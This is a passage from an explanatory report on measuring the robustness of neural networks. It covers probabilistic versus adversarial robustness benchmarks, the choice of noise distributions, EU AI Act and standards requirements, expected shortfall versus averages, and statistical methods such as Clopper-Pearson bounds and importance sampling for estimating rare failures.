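- AT-PR, a hybrid, also runs attacks, but trains on the altered image that has the largest region of other failures around it. The aim is to remove failures that take up a lot of space, because random noise is more likely to hit them.

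The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, so every permitted change to a pixel is equally likely. Small noise changes a pixel by up to 3% of its range and large noise by up to 12%. The two-level score uses small noise and a tolerance of 1%. The last column is accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the benchmark.

| Training | Nominal accuracy | Mean PR, small noise | Mean PR, large noise | Two-level score | Accuracy under attack |
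|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 89.82% | 0% |
| Corruption (uniform noise) | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 94.90% | 0% |
| Expected shortfall | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 92.56% | 0% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 98.24% | 44.01% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 98.01% | 46.34% |
| Adversarial (CLP) | 81.47% | 99.53% | 94.54% | 97.88% | 49.05% |
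| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 98.14% | 44.77% |

Adversarial training did well on both kinds of robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training for adversarial robustness usually produces probabilistic robustness too, but that the reverse does not hold, since corruption training improved the probabilistic scores but gave the network no protection against attacks. They tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that train specifically for probabilistic robustness.

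The rankings agree less within the stronger group. AT-PR had the highest mean PR but a lower accuracy under attack than any of the six adversarial methods. CLP had the highest accuracy under attack but the sixth-highest mean PR. The differences in mean PR are only a fraction of a percentage point, though, so the ranking by mean PR may not be meaningful.

A network can have a high mean PR and still fail often on some images. The network with standard training had a mean PR of 97.64%, but its two-level scores at tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10% were 89.82%, 93.48% and 95.04%. About 5% of the images therefore failed on more than a tenth of their noisy copies. Together with the mean, these scores imply that those images failed between 23% and 45% of the time on average, even though the noise was small and not chosen by an attacker.

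The probabilistic scores also leave out any accuracy that robust training loses on images without noise, because they cover only the images that the network classified correctly without noise. Accuracy under attack covers all images. Multiplying nominal accuracy by mean PR gives the share of all images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. Under small noise, this share is 92.6% for standard training, 93.3% for corruption training and 83.5% for adversarial training with PGD. Under large noise, the shares are 44.6%, 66.4% and 79.5%, respectively. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice for a camera with heavy noise or a system that may come under attack, but it would produce more wrong answers for a camera with slight noise and no attackers. For such a camera, Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that probabilistic methods may be unnecessary is hard to accept.

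Misclassified images are left out because a network that resists noise while giving the wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. Zhang and colleagues found that the published code for expected-shortfall training had included these images in the two-level score, and corrected it. A reader comparing two published scores therefore has to check which images each one covers.

### Choosing the distribution of variation

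Every probability of compliance depends on D. Take again the invented chip whose accuracy drops from 92% to 40% when its two device errors, each uniform between −1 and 1, add up to more than 1. With a requirement of 80%, the chip's score depends on how the errors vary together:

| Relation between the two errors | Probability of compliance | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 100% | 92% |
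| Independent | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| Always equal | 75% | 79% |

Each error has the same range and distribution in all three rows. Even an engineer who learned both distributions exactly by measuring thousands of devices one at a time could not tell from them whether the yield was 75% or 100%.

In PRBench, PR depended on the type of noise. For the network with standard training and pixel changes of up to 12%, the mean PR was 47.07% under uniform noise, 30.60% under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise, which has a more sharply peaked distribution. Adversarial training with PGD reduced these differences, with scores of 94.85%, 91.54% and 91.29%. Training with the same type of noise as the test was not always best. Against uniform noise of up to 8%, the network trained with uniform noise scored 90.92%, and the one trained with Gaussian noise scored 96.22%.

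When nobody has measured the distribution D, Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard one, which they say still gives useful information about the network. Other researchers expect the assessor to justify a distribution for each application. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say this is often infeasible. Real noise may also depend on the input. For example, a camera produces more noise in dark areas, and fast objects blur more than slow ones.

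Their alternative is to specify a set of possible distributions and use the one that gives the lowest score. In the two-error example, if the set contains the three relations in the table, the conservative score is 75%. If the set contains every possible distribution, it includes one in which both errors always equal 1, and the score is 0. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the conservative score equals adversarial robustness when the set is unrestricted. They also prove that, for any smaller set, the score lies between adversarial robustness and the ordinary probabilistic score for any distribution in the set.

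Nobody can try every distribution, so Wang and colleagues search for a harmful one. They build the noise from a mixture of Gaussians, usually seven, whose centres, spreads and proportions may depend on the image and its label. A small auxiliary network sets these values. They train this network for 50 passes through the data to make the classifier more likely to answer wrongly, keeping the classifier fixed and the noise within the permitted bound. Then they draw noise from the learned mixture and measure the classifier's accuracy on test images with that noise.

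The results below are for four networks trained on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to about 6%. The auxiliary network receives a summary of each image. Each classifier provided its own summaries in the main experiment, while ResNet18 provided them for all four in a further test.

| Classifier | Uniform noise | Learned noise, own summaries | Learned noise, ResNet18 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
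| ResNet18 | 97.21% | 76.29% | 76.27% |
| WRN50 | 96.25% | 81.32% | 77.26% |
| ResNet50 | 94.94% | 86.84% | 80.12% |
| VGG16 | 93.36% | 74.53% | 74.99% |

ResNet18 had the highest score under uniform noise but dropped to third under learned noise, while ResNet50 rose from third to first. Choosing a network by its score under uniform noise would therefore have favored one that was much more vulnerable to learned noise. The order under learned noise is the same in both columns, but ResNet50's lead over ResNet18 shrinks from 10.6 points to 3.9 when they share the same image summaries, which suggests that much of the larger lead came from a weaker search against ResNet50.

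The learned score is therefore conservative compared with ordinary noise, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that, for the ideal score, noise that can depend on the image is at least as harmful as noise that can't, because it has more freedom. Yet in their ResNet18 experiments, image-dependent noise gave a score of 84.17% and independent noise gave 73.25%, so the search clearly missed worse distributions in the image-dependent case. Noise that depended only on the label was the most harmful, at 64.88%. The score in the main results, for noise that could depend on both image and label, was 76.29%, which is also higher than the label-only score.

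A probability of compliance is only as reliable as the assumed distribution, and a precise-looking figure such as 97.21% gives false confidence. Reporting an average instead doesn't avoid this problem, because an average also depends on a distribution. In the two-error example, mean accuracy fell from 92% to 79% as the relation between the errors changed. Averaging over a list of sensor faults, as some benchmarks do, requires the same kind of assumption.

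However, an error in D can change a very small failure probability far more than it changes an average. Suppose that performance follows a normal distribution and the requirement is four standard deviations below the mean. About 32 variations in a million fail. If the true standard deviation is 25% larger than the engineer assumed, about 690 in a million fail, nearly 22 times as many. The mean doesn't change, and the average size of the deviations from it grows by only 25%.

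Using a mean over test images to represent performance in use also assumes that the test images resemble the ones users will supply. Zhao describes work that weights the results by an operational profile, a concept from software engineering that estimates how often each kind of input occurs in use. Most of the 15 studies of probabilistic robustness that Zhao lists are about image classification, where random pixel noise is easy to define.

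### Choosing the requirement

Someone also has to choose t. For a consumer chip, this may be the manufacturer or the buyer. In safety-critical industries, technical standards set acceptable levels of risk according to how much harm a failure could cause. Zhao cites IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and DO-178C for aircraft software. Regulators also use broader principles, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

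These standards apply to whole systems, and their units differ from those of probabilistic robustness. For a system that runs continuously, such as flight control, the usual measure is failures per hour. For one that acts only when called upon, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, it is the probability of failure per demand. The PGD network had a mean PR of 99.63% under small noise. If it processed ten pictures a second from a camera, or 36,000 an hour, it would give about 133 wrong answers an hour from noise alone. But a system that combines several pictures before acting might ignore almost all of these errors, unless they came in a row. For this reason, Zhao argues that safety is a property of the system and that looking at the model alone is misleading. How to translate a model's score into a rigorous claim about the system is still an open research question.

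The probability of compliance also doesn't measure how far failing chips fall below the requirement. Suppose two chip designs each have a 95% probability of meeting a requirement of 80% accuracy. The failing chips have an accuracy of 79% in the first design and 10% in the second. Both designs get the same score, although a buyer might not notice the failures of the first. With a requirement of 78%, they would score 100% and 95%, so measuring compliance at several requirements recovers some of the lost information. The expected shortfall, which here is the mean error rate over the worst 5% of chips, recovers more. It is 21% for the first design and 90% for the second.

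Classification has the same problem, since probabilistic robustness treats all wrong answers alike. Mu and Lim mention a car that misreads an altered stop sign as a speed limit. That counts as one failure, and so does confusing two speed limits 10 kilometres an hour apart. A developer could set a separate requirement for each kind of mistake, but would then have to choose several pass marks.

Mu and Lim object that the two-level score's tolerance is a new parameter that needs justification, and that a guarantee based on a finite number of tests adds another, the confidence level. A complete claim might be: "With 95% confidence, at least 98% of images keep the correct answer on at least 99% of noisy copies, for uniform noise of up to 3%." A reader would have to judge three percentages, a noise distribution and a bound before knowing whether the network was good enough. The simpler scores involve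 fewer choices only because they leave out some of this information.

### What the EU AI Act and technical standards specify

Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that these provisions contain no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A probability of compliance leaves out severity, so it could not by itself describe risk in the Act's sense.

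TR 24029-1 leaves the requirement just as open. ISO/IEC call an AI system robust if it keeps performing equally well "under any circumstances", which can include hardware failure. No system could literally meet this definition. In the practical part of the document, an assessor states a goal, plans and runs the tests, and compares the results with criteria chosen in advance, which for statistical tests are thresholds on one or more metrics. The document gives no numerical thresholds, leaving them to each case, and considers a system robust if its performance drop is "sufficiently low". It warns that a goal such as robustness to unfamiliar inputs is too vague, because a network could pass or fail depending on which inputs the tester picked. The document is an overview of methods, and nobody has to comply with it.

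Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply the details that the Act leaves out. Companies don't have to use them, but a system that follows them can be presumed to meet the law. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on subjects including robustness. The work was originally due in April 2025 but has taken longer than planned. In October of that year, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed it up by letting a draft skip the formal vote if its public enquiry has a positive result. Any comments on the draft then wait for the next version.

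CEN and CENELEC have finished EN 18286, a quality management standard for the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. The standard concerns how a company organises its work, so it cannot replace a standard on how robust a model must be. A Luxembourg government summary, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as drafts in July 2026.

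The European standard for robustness is further behind. In May 2025, the plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of a standard on trustworthiness, according to the project page for *AI trustworthiness framework* at DIN, the German standards institute. Part 2 now covers transparency. DIN lists robustness as a new Part 5 and accuracy as a separate project, both starting on 4 August 2026. When the robustness project began, developers therefore had no finished European standard from which to take a distribution, a metric or a pass mark for robustness. Internationally, a third part of the 24029 series has reached the final draft stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* describes it as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing statistical methods.

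A single pass mark for every industry would make little sense. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical systems that use the same general type of image network. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of attack. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in China and tested it on images from the United States. The relevant D and the consequences of a mistake differ between the two systems. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards for terms and principles, and separate standards for each field that list the variations to test and help developers choose metrics and thresholds.

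## When averages hide rare failures and when they do not

Three hypothetical models, each with a nominal accuracy of 90%, show how far an average and a compliance score can diverge. Model A loses 3 accuracy points under every variation. Model B loses 0.5 points in 99% of variations and 60 points in the other 1%. Model C also loses 0.5 points in 99% of variations, but only 11 points in the other 1%.

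B's mean loss is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 60, or 1.095 points, compared with 3 for A. A developer choosing by mean loss would pick B, whose accuracy falls to 30% in one variation out of a hundred.

### Eight scores for three models

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 3 | 1.095 | 0.605 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 0 | 5.92 | 1.04 |
| Compliance, permitted loss of 2 points | 0% | 99% | 99% |
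| Compliance, permitted loss of 10 points | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Loss at the 5th percentile of performance | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss at the 0.5th percentile of performance | 3 | 60 | 11 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 3 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 3 | 60 | 11 |

A has a higher probability of compliance than B when the permitted loss is 10 points, but a lower one when it is 2. B and C have the same probability at both limits, although B's failure is more than five times as large as C's.

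The standard deviation is lowest for A, but it measures how much the loss varies, not how large it is. A model that always lost 50 points would have a standard deviation of zero.

The 5th percentile doesn't show the failures of B and C because they affect only 1% of variations. The 0.5th percentile does, but it wouldn't change if B lost 90 points instead of 60 in the worst 0.4% of variations. This measure is called value-at-risk in finance, and Yamai and Yoshiba (2005) criticise it in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* for disregarding every loss beyond the chosen level.

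Expected shortfall depends on both the frequency and the size of the failures. But we have to choose what fraction of the variations to count as the worst, and the choice changes the ranking here. C has the lowest expected shortfall over the worst 5% of variations, and A has the lowest over the worst 1%.

### Calculating expected shortfall

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, define expected shortfall as the average loss in the worst 100α% of cases. For B and α = 5%, those cases are the 1% of variations that cost 60 points and another 4% that cost 0.5:

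(1 × 60 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 12.4

A common shortcut is to average every loss at least as large as the one at the percentile. For B, the loss at the 5th percentile is 0.5, and every variation has a loss at least that large, so the shortcut averages all the variations and gives the ordinary mean, 1.095. Acerbi and Tasche avoid this by counting only as many of the tied cases as needed to make up the worst 5%. Ties are common in tests of learned models, where most variations may do no harm.

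Expected shortfall also changes smoothly with the chosen fraction. As the fraction rises past 1%, B's percentile loss drops abruptly from 60 points to 0.5, while its expected shortfall falls from 60 at 1% to 54.6 at 1.1% and 30.3 at 2%.

Expected shortfall also has an advantage over a percentile when a system combines several models. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions a day, and each has an independent 4% chance of a bad day with 60 extra wrong answers. At the 5th percentile, each model has no extra wrong answers. But the chance that at least one has a bad day is 7.84%, so the pair has 60 extra wrong answers at the 5th percentile, even though the two separate scores add up to zero. The expected shortfall over the worst 5% of days is 48 for each model and 61.9 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 96. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the expected shortfall of a total is never larger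 than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls.

However, expected shortfall sometimes adds nothing to the mean. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove this for failures that are rarer than the chosen fraction. In terms of losses, their result is

expected shortfall = (mean loss − (1 − α) × smallest loss) / α

The formula applies when fewer than a fraction α of variations produce a loss above the smallest loss. For B, it gives (1.095 − 0.95 × 0.5) / 0.05, again 12.4. Two models with the same smallest loss, such as B and C, therefore rank in the same order by expected shortfall as by mean loss. A fourth model that lost 0.5 points in 96% of variations and 15.375 points in 4% would have the same mean loss and expected shortfall as B, although B's worst loss is almost four times as large. A tester would have to use a smaller α,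 such as 1%, to distinguish the two by expected shortfall.

Bourigault and colleagues found signs of the same effect in language-model workflows where a model answers a question and then reviews its answer several times. They compared two designs for using a fixed number of queries to estimate the average result of the worst 10% of runs. One design put more queries on the steps that most affect those runs, and the other put more on the steps that most affect the mean. On questions about financial reports, the two designs were usually almost identical, and the one based on the mean gave clearly more accurate estimates in 15 of 16 comparisons. On multiple-choice questions with more frequent failures and a heavy penalty for confident errors, the design based on the worst runs was clearly more accurate in 23 of 24.

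### What a mean guarantees

A low mean limits how often large losses can occur. If a share p of variations cost at least 10 points each, they add at least 10p to the mean, so p can be no more than a tenth of the mean loss. This is Markov's inequality again, now for losses instead of failure probabilities. For a loss L and any positive amount a,

P(L ≥ a) ≤ E(L) / a

where E(L) is the mean loss. B's chance of losing 10 points or more is therefore at most 1.095/10, or about 11%. The true figure is 1%. For A, the limit is 30%, although A never loses that much. Nobody could get a better limit from the mean alone, because a model that lost exactly 10 points in 10.95% of variations and nothing in the rest would have the same mean as B.

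The inequality sets a tighter limit on how often more severe failures can occur. Given B's mean, losses of 60 points or more can occur in at most 1.8% of variations. But the inequality is weak for very rare failures. Showing that losses of 10 points or more occur in at most one variation in a million would require a mean loss of no more than 0.00001 points. The inequality also requires that no loss be negative. If some variations improve accuracy, the gains cancel losses in the mean, and the limit no longer holds.

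The standard deviation σ can help. With μ as the mean loss, Cantelli's inequality states that, for any a above μ,

P(L ≥ a) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (a − μ)²)

For C and a loss of 10 points, this gives a bound of 1.2%, close to the true 1% and much tighter than the 6% from Markov's inequality. For B, it gives 31%, which is looser than Markov's 11% because B's standard deviation is large.

These inequalities hold for any distribution. If losses follow a normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation give the exact probability of compliance, without a separate compliance test. *About Robustness and Six Sigma Quality*, a page of engineering-software documentation, describes how to calculate this by counting the standard deviations between the mean and the limit. Suppose a model's losses are normal with a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2. A permitted loss of 10 points is 3.5 standard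 deviations above the mean, so about 233 variations in a million fail. The mean alone isn't enough, because the failure rate also depends heavily on the standard deviation.

The same calculation badly underestimates large losses for C. C's mean loss is 0.605 points and its standard deviation is 1.04, so a loss of 10 points is nine standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one variation in 10^18 would cause a loss that large, but one in a hundred actually does.

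### Where the normal calculation fails

A loss tends to be close to normally distributed when it is the sum of many small, independent effects. C's losses have two peaks, at 0.5 and 11 points, so they are not normally distributed. The spread within the larger peak does not indicate that the smaller one exists.

Thresholds are a common cause of two peaks. The invented chip in the discussion of derivatives keeps its full accuracy until its two device errors add up to more than 1, and then loses 52 points at once. Its accuracy therefore has two peaks even though the errors are smoothly distributed.

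Heavy tails are harder to notice. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. A standard example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled here to the mean of 3 and standard deviation of 2 used above. With a permitted loss of 7 points, the normal distribution gives a failure rate of 2.3% and the heavy-tailed one 2.0%. With a permitted loss of 10 points, the rates are 0.023% and 0.45%, so the heavy-tailed rate is 19 times higher. An engineer who checked the normal calculation only against the rate of losses above 7 points would find it accurate, but would greatly underestimate the rate of losses above 10 points by relying on it.

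A shared cause can make many devices in a fleet fail at once without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 1,000 devices has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, so the mean is ten failures a day. If the devices fail independently, the chance of more than 30 failures on one day is less than one in a million. If every failure comes from a faulty update that reaches all the devices at once, that chance is 1%, and all 1,000 fail together.

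Expected shortfall doesn't automatically solve these problems. *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk (3)* simulated financial returns under market stress and found that percentiles and expected shortfall may both underestimate the risk of assets with heavy tails. It also found that both may miss the tendency of large losses to occur together, although expected shortfall was less prone to this error.

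How often real models' results depart from a normal distribution seems to depend on the task. For *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained image classifiers and forecasting models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. They ran each of 122 combinations of model and task 100 times and tested the results for normality. The results were detectably non-normal for 12 of the 28 image combinations and 59 of the 94 forecasting combinations. Most of the departures among image classifiers were mild, and 37 of the 39 large departures were in forecasting.

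The forecasting results were also lopsided. Coakley and Gundersen counted a run as an outlier if it fell outside the middle half of the results by more than 1.5 times that half's width. A large sample from a normal distribution has about 0.35 outliers per 100 runs on each side. The forecasting models had 0.36 unusually good runs per 100, close to the normal rate, but 2.83 unusually bad ones. Image classifiers had 0.86 unusually good runs per 100 and 1.0 unusually bad ones.

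Coakley and Gundersen conclude that mean performance alone should not guide the choice of model. Their results support this advice more strongly for image classifiers than for forecasting models. Forecasting models with a lower mean error also tended to vary less between runs (a correlation of 0.42), so choosing by the mean would often have selected a steadier model too. Among image classifiers, they found no reliable relationship between the two. The study covers chance in training, not variation after release, and 100 runs are too few to describe failures that occur once in a thousand.

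### When metrics agree on a ranking

B and C have the same usual loss, but C's rare loss is smaller. C's loss is therefore no larger than B's at every percentile, so no mean, percentile, compliance score or expected shortfall can rank B above C. B has a smaller loss than A at most percentiles, but A has the smaller loss at the lowest ones, so their ranking depends on which percentiles a score includes and how much weight it gives them.

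McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) developed a general account of such disagreements in *Robustness Metrics*, a different work from the product-design review of the same name. They studied plans for water supply and flood protection, for which nobody can agree on the probabilities of future climates. Each plan gets a performance value in every scenario, and a robustness metric turns those values into one number in three steps:

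1. Transform the performance values. The metric may keep them as they are, convert them to pass or fail, or convert them to regret, the difference from the best plan in the same scenario.
2. Select scenarios, such as all of them, the worst one or the one at a given percentile.
3. Combine the selected values, for instance by taking their mean or variance. A metric that selects a single scenario can skip this step.

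The four classes of metric from product design differ in the information they need, while this scheme describes how a metric is calculated. The scheme can also describe expected shortfall, which McPhail and colleagues did not include.

| Score | Value used | Scenarios selected | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | Loss | All | Mean |
| Probability of compliance | Pass or fail | All | Mean |
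| Percentile performance | Loss | The one at the percentile | Nothing |
| Expected shortfall | Loss | The worst stated fraction | Mean |
| Worst case | Loss | The worst | Nothing |
| Largest regret | Regret | The one with most regret | Nothing |

The probability of compliance is also an average, and it differs from mean loss only in that each result is scored as one for a pass or zero for a failure before averaging. A developer could also compare A and B by regret, which is how much more a model loses in a given variation than the better of the two. A's largest regret is 2.5 points, in the variations where B loses only 0.5, and B's largest is 57 points, so a developer who wanted to minimise the largest regret would choose A.

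McPhail and colleagues tested the scheme on three cases. For southern Adelaide, Australia, they compared 72 plans for extending the water supply in 125 scenarios, scoring each plan by the share of years in which supply met demand. For Lake Como, Italy, they compared 19 rules for releasing water in 28 climate scenarios, with separate scores for flooding and irrigation. For the Waas, an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta, they compared 11 flood-protection plans in 3,000 scenarios, with separate scores for damage and casualties. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two metrics ranked the plans in the same order. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each metric agreed with the mean.

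| Metric compared with the mean | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Best case | 88% | 53% | 77% | 96% | 82% |
| Total shortfall below the plan's own median | 67% | 92% | 11% | 87% | 78% |
| Peakedness of the distribution | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

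The mean and the worst case agreed on at least 90% of pairs of plans in four of the five columns. In those four, choosing by the average would rarely have favoured a plan with a poorer worst case. In Adelaide they agreed on only 41%, because many plans had a reliability of 0% in the worst scenario and so tied on the worst case. Under the paper's definition, a pair that ties on only one metric doesn't count as agreement, so many of the disagreements are probably ties rather than reversals. A worst-case score helps little in choosing between plans when most of them fail completely in the worst case.

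The mean and the shortfall metric do conflict for irrigation from Lake Como, where they agreed on only 11% of pairs. The shortfall metric adds up how far a plan falls below its own median in its worse scenarios. McPhail and colleagues attribute the unusually low agreement to changes in the timing of snowmelt, which affect the release rules unevenly. Another reason may be that a rule with a high median has further to fall, as B does compared with A.

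Agreement between metrics depended most on how each metric combines the selected values. Peakedness often disagreed with the other metrics because it describes the shape of a distribution rather than its level. McPhail and colleagues also warn about metrics that merge the mean and variance into one number, because variance penalises unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones. For example, if A improved so that it lost nothing in half of all variations, its standard deviation would rise from 0 to 1.5 points. *How robust is a robust policy?* compared five metrics on a European energy policy and found it more informative to treat the mean and the spread as separate goals.

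The pairwise results don't include the pass-or-fail metric, so they don't show how often a mean and a probability of compliance would disagree. The scenarios also have no probabilities, so the "mean" is just an average over a list, like the averages over sensor faults.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), a study of language models, found even closer agreement between the mean and expected shortfall, although it emphasises the differences. It tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three other language models, some of them also under test, scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The study combined these scores into one risk score per prompt, and compared the models by mean risk and by expected shortfall, the average over the worst 5% of prompts.

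The paper reports that models with similar mean risk can differ more than twofold in the worst 5%, but its summary of the 11 models doesn't support this. The closest pair by mean, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had mean risks of 0.449 and 0.463 and worst-5% scores of 3.78 and 3.50, a difference of 8%. Of the 55 possible pairs, this is also the only one whose order differs between the two scores. From the safest model to the riskiest, mean risk rises by a factor of about 14 and the worst-5% score by a factor of 5. The average would have served almost as well for choosing among these models on these prompts, though the worst-5% score gives a better idea of how bad the bad answers were.

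### The case for averages

One argument for averages is that they don't require a pass mark. B does better if the permitted loss is 2 points and A does better if it is 10, so a developer with no good reason for either number could pick the one that made their product look better.

But taking the mean loss also involves a choice, because it treats a 1% chance of losing 60 points as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of 0.6 points. This may be reasonable for an application that sorts holiday photographs. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, the mean harm is 9 for A, 36.2 for B and 1.5 for C, and B drops from second place to last. Mean harm is still an average, so much of the dispute is about what to average. A mean can give rare failures their proper weight if the measure of harm is well chosen, but choosing that measure is at least as hard as choosing a pass mark.

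Averages are useful to an operator who experiences many variations. If a company processes 10,000 batches of images with B, each under a new and independent variation, its average loss will almost certainly be between 0.9 and 1.3 points. With A, the average loss would be 3 points. The average is less useful to someone who buys a single chip, because that chip's errors are fixed for life. The buyer gets one draw from the distribution, and good results on other people's chips don't make up for a bad one.

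Averages are also easy to combine. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) notes that the mean of separate expected losses is the overall expected loss, but the mean of separate tail scores need not be the overall tail score. Suppose a company runs a model at 20 sites of equal size. The model might lose 60 points in every case at one site and nothing elsewhere, or it might lose 60 points in 5% of the cases at every site.

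| Score | One bad site | Failures at every site |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, calculated in any order | 3 | 3 |
| Worst 5% of all cases together | 60 | 60 |
| Worst 5% at each site, then the mean over sites | 3 | 60 |
| Mean at each site, then the worst 5% of sites | 60 | 3 |

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses the version that pools all cases, arguing that safety depends on large errors being rare in the whole population, whatever their origin. As the table shows, that version can't distinguish one disastrous site from occasional failures everywhere, and neither can the mean. To tell these situations apart, a company has to keep the results for each site.

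The strongest practical argument is sampling error. In *Why risk is so hard to measure*, Danielsson and Zhou (2015) found that financial risk forecasts are extremely uncertain with small samples, and that expected shortfall is less certain than a percentile. Yamai and Yoshiba found that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than a percentile for the same accuracy. With 100 random variations of B, the standard error is about 0.6 points for the mean and about 12 points for the expected shortfall over the worst 5%.

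The mean is no better than the expected shortfall at telling B and C apart. The expected shortfall has 20 times the standard error, but the gap between B and C is also 20 times as large, 9.8 points instead of 0.49. Averages are easy to estimate unless the results include rare, extreme values, which affect the average but may be missing from a small sample. For example, there is a 37% chance that 100 random variations all miss B's bad 1%. The tester would then measure a loss of exactly 0.5 points every time, and B would look at least as good as A on all eight scores.

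## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

### What a clean test result shows

If model B passes 100 tests under random variations, a tester can still rule out high failure rates. Let p be the probability of failure, which is one minus the probability of compliance. The probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. At p = 3%, 100 tests would all pass only 4.8% of the time, so 100 passes rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. For any large n, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit close to 3/n.

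One thousand independent tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But a model that fails once in 2,000 uses would still pass all 1,000 tests 61% of the time. The tests also have to be independent samples of the variation being studied. If that variation is the difference between analogue chips, classifying a million images on one chip counts as only one test.

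When some tests fail, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval gives a lower and an upper limit on the failure rate. There is a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as observed if the true rate is at the lower limit, and of seeing at most that many if it is at the upper limit. Ten failures in 10,000 tests give an estimate of 0.1% and an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to show how uncertain an estimate from 10,000 samples can be. With no failures in n tests, the upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side rather than 5%.

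A related rule, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, bounds performance instead of a failure rate. With 95% confidence, the worst of 59 random tests is at least as bad as the 5th percentile of performance, because the probability that all 59 miss the worst 5% of variations is only 0.95^59, or 4.85%. The rule holds for any distribution, so it avoids the errors of the normal calculation. At the same confidence, covering 99% of variations takes 299 tests, and covering 99.9% takes 2,995. For B, there is a 55% chance that the worst of 59 tests would be a loss of only 0.5 points. That bound is correct for 95% of variations, but the 60-point losses are among the other 5%.

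Even a tiny failure probability matters if people use the model often enough. If each of n independent uses fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It gives one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one is 63% for a single day and 99.9% for a week. Even a thousand tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

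*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that thinks one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to show with 95% confidence that its cars are worth deploying, and it might have to start again after any change to the software.

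### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws variations from a new distribution Q, the proposal, which favours likely failures. Each failure then counts according to how common its variation is under the real distribution D compared with Q:

p ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ F(dᵢ) D(dᵢ)/Q(dᵢ)

Here F(d) is 1 if variation d causes a failure and 0 otherwise. D(d) and Q(d) are the probabilities of drawing d from D and Q, and the ratio D(d)/Q(d) is the weight of d.

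Suppose one chip in 10,000 has a manufacturing flaw, half of the flawed chips fail, and no others do. The true failure probability is then 0.00005. A random sample of 1,000 simulated chips has a 90% chance of containing no flawed chips. If the tester instead gives half of the simulated chips the flaw, about 250 of the 1,000 fail. The flaw is 5,000 times as common in this simulation as in reality, so each failure is counted as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimate is (250/5,000)/1,000, or 0.00005. Its standard error is about 5.5% of the estimate. Random testing would need about 6.7 million chips to be as precise.

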